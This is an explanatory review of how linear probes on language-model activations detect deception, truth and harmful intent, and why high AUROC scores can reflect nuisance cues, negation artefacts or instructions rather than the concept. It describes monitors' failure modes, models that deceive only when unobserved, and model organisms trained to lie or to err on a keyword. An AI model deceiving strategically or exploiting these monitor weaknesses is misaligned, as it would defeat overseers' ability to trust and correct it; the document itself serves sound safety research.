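# Construct Validity of Safety Probes: What High Detection Scores Show About Deception, Truth and Harmful Intent in Language Models

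## Probes, detection scores and construct validity

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, and most of this computation is not visible in the text. A safety probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and scores them for a property that matters for safety, such as whether the model is deceiving its user, whether a statement is false, or whether a request has a harmful purpose. Probes are attractive because a competent lie reads like an honest answer. Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that researchers increasingly propose such probes as automated monitors, which would score a model's output for deception without a human labelling it.

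Some probes score close to the maximum on their test data, but a high score may not show that the model itself represents deception, truth or harmful intent. For example, if every deceptive example in a data set begins with an instruction to lie, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction instead of the lie. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests and in the 1950s adopted the term "construct validity", which researchers now also use in the study of language models.

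### How a probe is made

Training a probe starts with labelled texts. Suppose a researcher has 500 dialogues in which a model deceives someone and 500 in which it is honest. She runs each one through the model without changing its weights and stores the activations at one layer and one token. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. For each dialogue, she now has a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers and a label, deceptive or honest.

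The simplest way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation vector of the honest dialogues from that of the deceptive ones. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the honest dialogues average (1, 2) while the deceptive ones average (3, 2). The difference, (2, 0), is a direction in activation space. To score a new text, the researcher projects its activations onto that direction by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products. A text with activations (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 7 = 5. The honest average scores 2 and the deceptive average scores 6, so the probe classifies the new text as deceptive because its score is closer to the deceptive average.

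Logistic regression is the other common method. It also produces one weighted sum, but an optimizer searches for the weights that best separate the two sets, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Both methods produce a linear probe, which is a probe that computes a single weighted sum.

Building a probe involves many small choices. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. This version is a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and uses activations from every token of the response. For two Chinese models, the same paper tried ten honest-or-deceptive instructions and every layer, then chose layer 47 for one model and layer 20 for the other. A probe's layer is thus often chosen because it gives good detection,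 so a fair test needs data that was not used in that search.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception and finds that they differ most in the composition of their training data. One of them uses 129,776 responses. By contrast, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) defines a "deception direction" with just two pairs of yes/no statements that the model makes about itself.

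Both fitting methods pick up anything that separates the two sets, however much data there is. If the deceptive dialogues are also longer, or talk more about secrets, the difference between the averages includes length and secrets along with deception. Properties that are distinct from the concept but occur alongside it in the data are called nuisance attributes. Researchers try to cancel them with contrast pairs, which are near-identical texts meant to differ only in the property of interest. This helps a good deal, but the texts in a pair may differ by a word or an instruction, which the probe could pick up instead of the concept.

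### AUROC and the choice of test data

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a deceptive answer, higher than a randomly chosen negative example.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest answer, in which the deceptive answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs. The deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three honest answers, and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

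Only the order of the scores matters here. Anyone who wants to use the probe as an alarm must also pick a threshold and monitor the false positive rate, the share of negative examples that the probe wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example catches two of the three deceptive answers and flags one honest answer in three. At 0.65, it still catches two and flags no honest answers. At 0.35, it catches all three but again flags one honest answer in three.

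Researchers commonly split one data set, fit the probe on one part and compute AUROC on the rest. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls this in-distribution test the standard criterion. It can expose a probe that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a cue running through the whole data set, because the cue is in both parts. An out-of-distribution test uses texts that differ from the training data in topic, style or the method of getting the model to deceive. Kumar found that deception probes with standard training were fragile when the writing style changed, and that more varied training texts brought the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. This is good evidence about style, but a probe could pass this test and still fail in a new kind of scenario, because test data differ from the training data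 only in particular respects.

Klein shows that even an AUROC of 1 can't establish what a score measures. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N be the same indicator for a nuisance attribute. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second probe scores positives at 1 or 1.5 and negatives at 0 or 0.5. Every positive still outranks every negative, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. Yet a change in N alone moves the second score by 0.5, half as much as a change in the concept.

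A score that ignores the concept can also have a high AUROC. Suppose the nuisance appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, and the score is N. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of positive-negative pairs, only the positive example has the nuisance, so it scores higher. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count half each. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the score contains no information about the concept beyond its correlation with the nuisance. If the nuisance appears in every positive and no negative, as an instruction to lie may do in a deception data set, the AUROC is 1.

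### What psychologists mean by validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of construct validity. A construct is an attribute that psychologists postulate and that a test score supposedly reflects, such as anxiety or hostility. Some uses of tests need no construct. For example, an employer may only need to check whether scores on a block-handling test correlate with an outcome he cares about. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured. Deception in a language model looks like a clear case, because the labels in deception data sets record that the model was prompted to lie or that an answer was false, and few people would accept either as a definition of deception.

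Their worked example concerns a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another possible explanation is that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore compares X with other measures and finds that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. The near-zero correlations are important evidence because they make it hard to argue that X measures ambition.

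Cronbach and Meehl also warn about results that are too good. Children of different ages overlap in intelligence, so a test item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect. Similarly, if a model sometimes disobeys an instruction to lie, a probe that perfectly separates instructed from uninstructed answers has probably detected the instruction rather than the lie.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished two kinds of evidence for a test's validity. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement with measures of something else, and they noted that psychologists have rejected tests that lacked it. For example, parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23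 to 0.31, and with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48, which gives no reason to believe that social intelligence is a separate trait.

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because a test's format and content both affect its scores. A deception probe's training set likewise combines deception with one particular way of eliciting it. Convergent evidence for the probe might be agreement with a second probe trained on quite different scenarios. For discriminant evidence, a researcher can edit a text to change only a feature other than deception and check whether the score stays the same.

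Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviewers liked the service, using data in which opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, several probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. When an edit reversed only the opinion of the food, those probes' "service" scores moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between satisfied and dissatisfied reviews. For the best probes trained on data without the correlation, the shift was 2% to 28%. Restaurant sentiment is very different from deception, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but the method should carry over wherever researchers can identify the nuisance variable and change it separately.

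The psychologists' most useful point for probes is that validity is a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and Messick (1995) made this idea central to his account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Whether a probe is valid therefore depends on what its score is taken to mean. The same score could be sound evidence that a response resembles instructed lying but poor evidence that the model intends to mislead anyone. Validity is also "a matter of degree", as Messick (1990) put it in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*.

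Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. For instance, deception can work through true statements, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* observes that some probes their developers present as deception probes are, in effect, trained to detect lies. Or the test may be too broad, so that scores vary with things unrelated to the construct. Messick includes unintended clues in a task's format, which let people answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

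### Three claims behind one number

With a high AUROC in hand, researchers often move between three claims that need different evidence.

- The score predicts the label on this data. AUROC on held-out examples is enough to establish it. The term for this property is decodability.
- The score follows the concept when other things change. A deception score should rise when a model lies without an instruction to do so, and stay low when an honest answer happens to mention lying. This takes out-of-distribution tests and discriminant evidence, and it holds only for the kinds of change that somebody has tried.
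- The model represents the concept and uses it. This is a claim about the model, and the natural evidence is an intervention: alter the activations along the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and see whether behaviour changes as it should.

Decodability does not guarantee that a score follows the concept, as the service probes illustrate. Even a score that does follow the concept could draw on information that the model computes but never uses. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the probe may miss information that the model carries. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that a truth probe can fail even when the true-or-false label can still be recovered linearly from the activations.

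Some researchers have tried to include such distinctions in their standards. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a truth probe to produce output that correlates with truth, generalize to new phrasings and domains, and abstain on statements that are neither true nor false. It also requires the model to have a mechanism for tracking truth and to use that mechanism to compute its output. According to the paper, a probe that confidently classifies statements with no truth value as true or false has probably learned a spurious correlation.

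By 2022, researchers studying earlier language models had concluded that probe accuracy alone shows neither that a model encodes a property nor that it uses it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed this work and experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a decodable property from a model's activations and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. Memorization is probably a smaller worry for a linear safety probe that holds up on new data, but the probe's accuracy still does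 not show that the model uses the property.

Researchers interpret high scores on safety probes in three main ways. Some hold that a probe has found the model's own representation of deception, falsehood or harmful intent if it detects that concept reliably, especially on data unlike its training set. Others hold that a high score supports no claim about the concept until someone has ruled out the triggers, topics, formats and prompts that accompany it in the data, because the probe may be detecting one of these instead. Still others hold that a monitor has to flag the right cases under the conditions in which people will use it, and that its users can leave open the separate question of whether the model represents the concept.

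## The view that strong detection reveals an internal concept

On this view, a probe detects falsehood because the model has already computed what is false, and the probe only has to read the result. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, extends the idea to lying. It argues that a model that deceives strategically, for example only when it will not get caught, has to keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably needs a strong representation of the truth it is concealing and of the fact that it is deceiving. A probe could find that representation even if nothing in the model's output revealed the deception. The paper concedes that a probe can also pick out the wrong representation and then generalize poorly.

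Researchers have mostly tested the idea on truth, because they can label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true without deciding what a model intends. Supporters argue that a linear probe is too simple to compute whether a statement is true, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain the answer in an accessible form. If it also succeeds on topics absent from its training data, they infer that it probably detects something more general than facts about cities or animals. And if changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answers, they conclude that the model is using the information. The main experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are small by the standards of 2026.

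Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest that a model trained to predict text may keep track of truth because knowing whether a sentence is true helps to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to explain that people once believed this, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model, using data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models. This is one way a truth representation could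 arise, but it does not show that any particular probe has found such a representation.

### What a linear probe cannot work out for itself

The sentences "Tripoli is in Libya" and "Rome is in Italy" are true, while "Tripoli is in Italy" and "Rome is in Libya" are false. If a model's activations recorded only which city and which country a sentence mentions, a linear probe could only give each name a weight and add up the weights. The true pair and the false pair contain the same four names, so their total scores would be equal, and the probe could not rank both true sentences above both false ones. If a linear probe does separate them, the model must already have combined the city with the country.

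This rules out a probe that looks up the facts on its own, but it does not show that the model computed whether each sentence is true. The model may instead have computed that "Tripoli" and "Libya" are closely associated, which would separate these four sentences just as well.

Comparisons between numbers are even weaker evidence. If the activations contained x and y as separate quantities, a linear probe could check "x is larger than y" by computing x − y, but it would then get "x is smaller than y" exactly backwards. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found a similar pattern in the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, where true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70-billion-parameter version, they separated in the same direction, as expected if that model represents truth more abstractly.

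A linear probe can also memorize its training data. Azaria and Mitchell read 4,096 activations for each statement, which gives a linear probe enough weights to fit almost any labels on a few hundred statements. Their own classifier was more powerful, a small neural network with three hidden layers. To check for memorization, they shuffled the true and false labels, and the network then reached only 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% on the real labels. They also trained the same kind of network on representations from BERT, an older language model, and it averaged 54% on new topics, barely better than guessing. The original network therefore probably used something specific to the newer models, although it could have combined activations in ways that a linear probe cannot.

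### A search without labels

A probe trained on human labels might learn what the labellers thought instead of what the model represents. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by training without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

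For each question, the researcher writes one version answered "Yes" and another answered "No" and stores the activations of both. She subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. A linear probe, followed by a function that squeezes its output between 0 and 1, gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. An optimizer then searches for the direction that minimizes this loss over n questions:

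L = (1/n) Σ [ (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² ]

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, so a probe could minimize this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything. The squared minimum prevents this because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near 0. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

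Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten data sets, covering sentiment, topic classification, common sense and other tasks. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten data sets. For the other five, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In some cases a single pair of statements was enough to find a useful direction. The method's scores still depended slightly on labels, because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true" and the researchers counted whichever reading was more accurate.

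The result makes it unlikely that human labels create the direction. But any property that differs between the two versions of a question can satisfy the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent such property left after the subtraction is not necessarily knowledge.

### Transfer to new topics and tasks

A probe that has only learned facts about cities should fail on statements about animals. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics and tested their classifier each time on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. These figures are for the best of five layers, which slightly inflates them. On 245 statements that OPT had written, accuracy was only 56% to 64%,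 depending on the layer. Many of those statements were vaguer, which may explain part of the drop.

Burns and colleagues also found that their probes transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews, where the question is whether the review is positive, averaged 71.8% accuracy across tasks. That was slightly better than the average for probes trained and tested on the same task.

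Marks and Tegmark designed their data sets to test probes on statements that differ more from the training data. Each basic set has one topic and one sentence template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Other sets negate these statements or join two with "and" or "or". On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons scored above 95% on the Spanish translations. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so topic words cannot explain the result.

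Plausibility could explain the truth probes' success, because true statements are often also likelier pieces of text. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. Those probes did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be likelier, but worse than chance on some sets where they don't. For instance, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Likelihood therefore can't explain the truth probes' success on those sets.

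If a probe transfers between data sets, its success cannot be explained by a cue found in only one of them, but the probe could still be detecting a property that accompanies truth in all of them. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Later studies found that transfer is less reliable than these results suggest. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each task and found that many failed on the others. Probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, argue that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic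 Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a change of register left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a switch to a different body of text caused failures.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* is more favourable to this view. Its probe generalized across data sets, and generalized better when trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, than on city locations. Poor transfer can therefore result from a narrow training set. Still, the evidence is much stronger for a direction that works across similar factual statements than for one that works across every task.

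### The problem of negation

The best-known failure of transfer involves negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B, training ten versions for each test and keeping the best. It scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements.

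Azaria and Mitchell's examples could not have revealed the problem, because the two negated sentences among them, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", are both false. A classifier that labelled every negated sentence false would have got both right.

Accuracy below 50% is more informative than accuracy at chance, because it means the classifier was wrong more often than right. A probe that detected how closely words are associated could produce this result. "Earth" and "sun" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the probe would score the negated sentence as true.

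Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that models do represent truth but that it takes two directions to describe how. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then approximately

tG + tsP

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. For true statements, this gives G + P in the affirmative and G − P in the negative.

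The formula explains why probes fail on negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction G + P, so its score for a true negated statement is (G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|². If P is longer than G, the score is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If they are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this, because the P terms cancel and the difference of averages points along G.

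This account fits several other results. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction in later layers. The formula predicts this progression if G grows relative to P from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same progression in probe scores. Probes trained on plain statements scored nearly perfectly on such statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked true and false statements almost completely in reverse. Probes in the middle layers generalized well. Choosing a layer by its score on plain statements would therefore not have ruled out layer 4.

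The account may also explain why 550 extra statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They also trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements, and in a difference of averages, that mixture would reduce the contribution of P by only about 7%. This figure is only a rough guide because their classifier was a neural network.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers another hypothesis, that generalization depends more on the language model than on the probe. Marks and Tegmark's better results with larger models partly support this. But Levinstein and Herrmann's model was larger than Llama 2 13B, on which probes generalized well, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

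Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether probes respond to the meaning of a negation or just to an extra word. They applied contrast-consistent search to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and, as a control, replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Consistency scores got worse only in models that had treated opposite statements coherently, which suggests that those models' original scores depended on what "not" means.

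Bürger and colleagues' reply answers the objection for negation, provided that the training data include enough negated sentences. It may not hold for other changes to a sentence, because another feature could correlate with truth in the training data and with falsehood elsewhere.

### Changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark also changed activations to test whether the model uses the information their probes read. To find where information about truth affects the output, they first gave the model a prompt that ended with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied in activations from a run on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", one token and one layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer TRUE.

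For the main experiment, they added the probe's direction to the activations at those tokens when the statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. They then measured how far the model's answer moved, as a fraction of the gap between false and true statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If adding the direction moves false statements to +0.3, they have moved 0.9 across a gap of 1.2, an effect of 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

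The table gives some of Marks and Tegmark's results. In every case they tested the effect on Spanish translations, which none of these probes had seen in training.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
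| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The large effects are good evidence that the model uses information along these directions. A direction learned from data about cities changed the model's output about Spanish words, which would be surprising if the probe had captured only geography.

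The results also show that detection accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction a probe finds. The different types of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet on the 13B model the effect of adding the cities direction was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of averages. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid interference from other features, which separates the examples better but moves the probe's direction away from the one that represents truth.

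The last row is a problem for this view, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which contains no facts, also changed the model's answers substantially. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish set, so the experiment may partly be changing the model's estimate of how plausible a statement is. Marks and Tegmark suggest this explanation themselves, but say they could not explain the size of the effect. The model's only task was also to label statements TRUE or FALSE, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the same information when it responds to users.

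### Right answers behind wrong outputs

A safety probe is most useful when the model's output is false, so the view needs evidence from such cases. Burns and colleagues started prompts with wrongly answered questions, hoping that models would imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model was apparently unaffected, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so its accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because the prompt encouraged false answers.

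In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make errors when a particular keyword appeared in the prompt. Probes recovered the correct answer even when the output was wrong, so they could not have been simply predicting what the model was about to say. That explanation remains possible whenever outputs and truth agree. This finding perhaps comes closest to what a lie detector needs to do. But training a model to make errors in response to a keyword may leave its ordinary way of finding the answer intact, whereas deception that arises in other ways might disrupt it.

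*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes and two other detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, as this view would predict. Cooney also built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour, and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, though Cooney attributes this partly to having selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

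Probes can also fail on role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger co-wrote, collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes it tested failed to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

A probe that tracked truth perfectly would still miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, trained truth probes on three models using Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of lies but only 47% to 57% of answers that were misleading without being false. Probes trained and tested on statements inside short dialogues flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading answers. Some of those answers, such as a sentence about African predators in reply to a question about what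 a hippopotamus eats, do not address the question, so the dialogue probes may partly be detecting irrelevance.

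## The view that a high score can come from something else

Sceptics about safety probes question whether a high score shows that a model represents truth or deception, because nuisance attributes can also raise a probe's AUROC. They can still accept that models have such representations.

Klein's two scores, T and T + αN, both have an AUROC of 1 as long as α is below 1, although only the second moves when the nuisance changes. With a larger α, the nuisance matters more than the concept, and a test can still miss it. If α is 1.5, the possible scores are:

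| Concept | Nuisance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2.5 |
| Present | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Present | 1.5 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 |

Suppose a probe adds 1 to an example's score when the concept is present and 1.5 when the nuisance is present. If the nuisance always accompanies the concept, every positive example scores 2.5 and every negative one scores 0, so the AUROC is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (2.5 against 1.5, 2.5 against 0, and 1 against 0) and lower in the fourth (1 against 1.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. If only examples with exactly one of the two are tested, every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 1.5, so the AUROC is 0.

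A probe that detects only the nuisance can still score high when the test data contain some exceptions. Suppose the nuisance appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. The positive example scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of positive-negative pairs, and the two examples tie in another 18%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Testing on the disagreements exposes this probe, but it would not expose one with an α of 0.5, which scores the positives among them at 1 and the negatives at 0.5. That probe ranks every case correctly only if the concept is all or nothing. If mild deception adds only 0.4 to the score, a mildly deceptive answer without the nuisance ranks below an honest answer with it. A more direct test is to edit only the nuisance and measure how far the score moves.

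### Editing only the nuisance

Klein ran this test on four pairs of concept and nuisance, including the restaurant reviews, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, varying the layer, fitting method and settings. The nuisance matched the concept in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples.

Klein measures decodability as AUROC on held-out data with the same correlation between concept and nuisance as the training data. Klein measures counterfactual sensitivity as the average change in score when an edit reverses only the nuisance, divided by the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. That gap is calculated on data where concept and nuisance are uncorrelated. For the score T + αN, the gap is 1 and the edit moves the score by α, so the sensitivity is α. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance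 moves the score as far as changing the concept.

The restaurant reviews came with edits in which crowd workers had changed the opinion of the food. For the other pairs, a language model made small changes, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models then judged every edit, and Klein kept those that both accepted. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which changed the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

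The table gives the results for 90% correlation. The sensitivities are for probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC.

| Concept | Nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Best AUROC, Gemma | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
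| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The clearest case is the occupation probes, which had almost perfect AUROC. In some of them, changing only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography still moved the score by as much as 42% of the way between nurse and surgeon. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC would not reliably have avoided this, because the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to these changes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

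Checking that a probe responds to the concept also failed to show whether it responds to other things. When an edit reversed the opinion of the service, the score of every near-best restaurant probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as it should. But the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two product-review rows show that a probe can rely on a cue with no real connection to the concept, because an accidental correlation in the training data is enough. In ordinary reviews, negation is more common when the writer is unhappy (64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones), while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). But when Klein made each cue match the sentiment 90% of the time, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation.

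Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the effect. For occupation and both kinds of product review, the near-best probes' average sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero. Some restaurant probes on Qwen remained more sensitive, and individual scores moved more than the average did because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Klein attributes part of what remained to overlap in the model's activations, which balanced training data cannot remove. The directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical, so a change along one is also a change along the other.

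A remedy that takes less work is to choose among existing probes by their AUROC on the cases where concept and nuisance disagree. On the restaurant reviews, this lowered Qwen's average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and ordinary AUROC by 0.012. When Klein added probes fitted after removing the nuisance's direction from the activations, the same rule lowered average sensitivity to 0.34. But for both steps, a researcher must first think of the nuisance and label it.

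The closest Klein comes to testing a safety concept is an additional test on toxic online comments, where the nuisance is any mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. When toxicity and these mentions were 90% correlated in the training data, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma. On comments where the two disagreed, the near-best probes scored only 0.29 to 0.43, so they usually ranked a harmless comment about these groups above a toxic comment that mentioned neither. This is an example of an α above 1. Near-best probes trained on uncorrelated data scored 0.81 to 0.84 on the same kind of comparison. Klein kept this test out of the main results because the judges rejected most of the edits, but the comparison on disagreements does not depend on edits.

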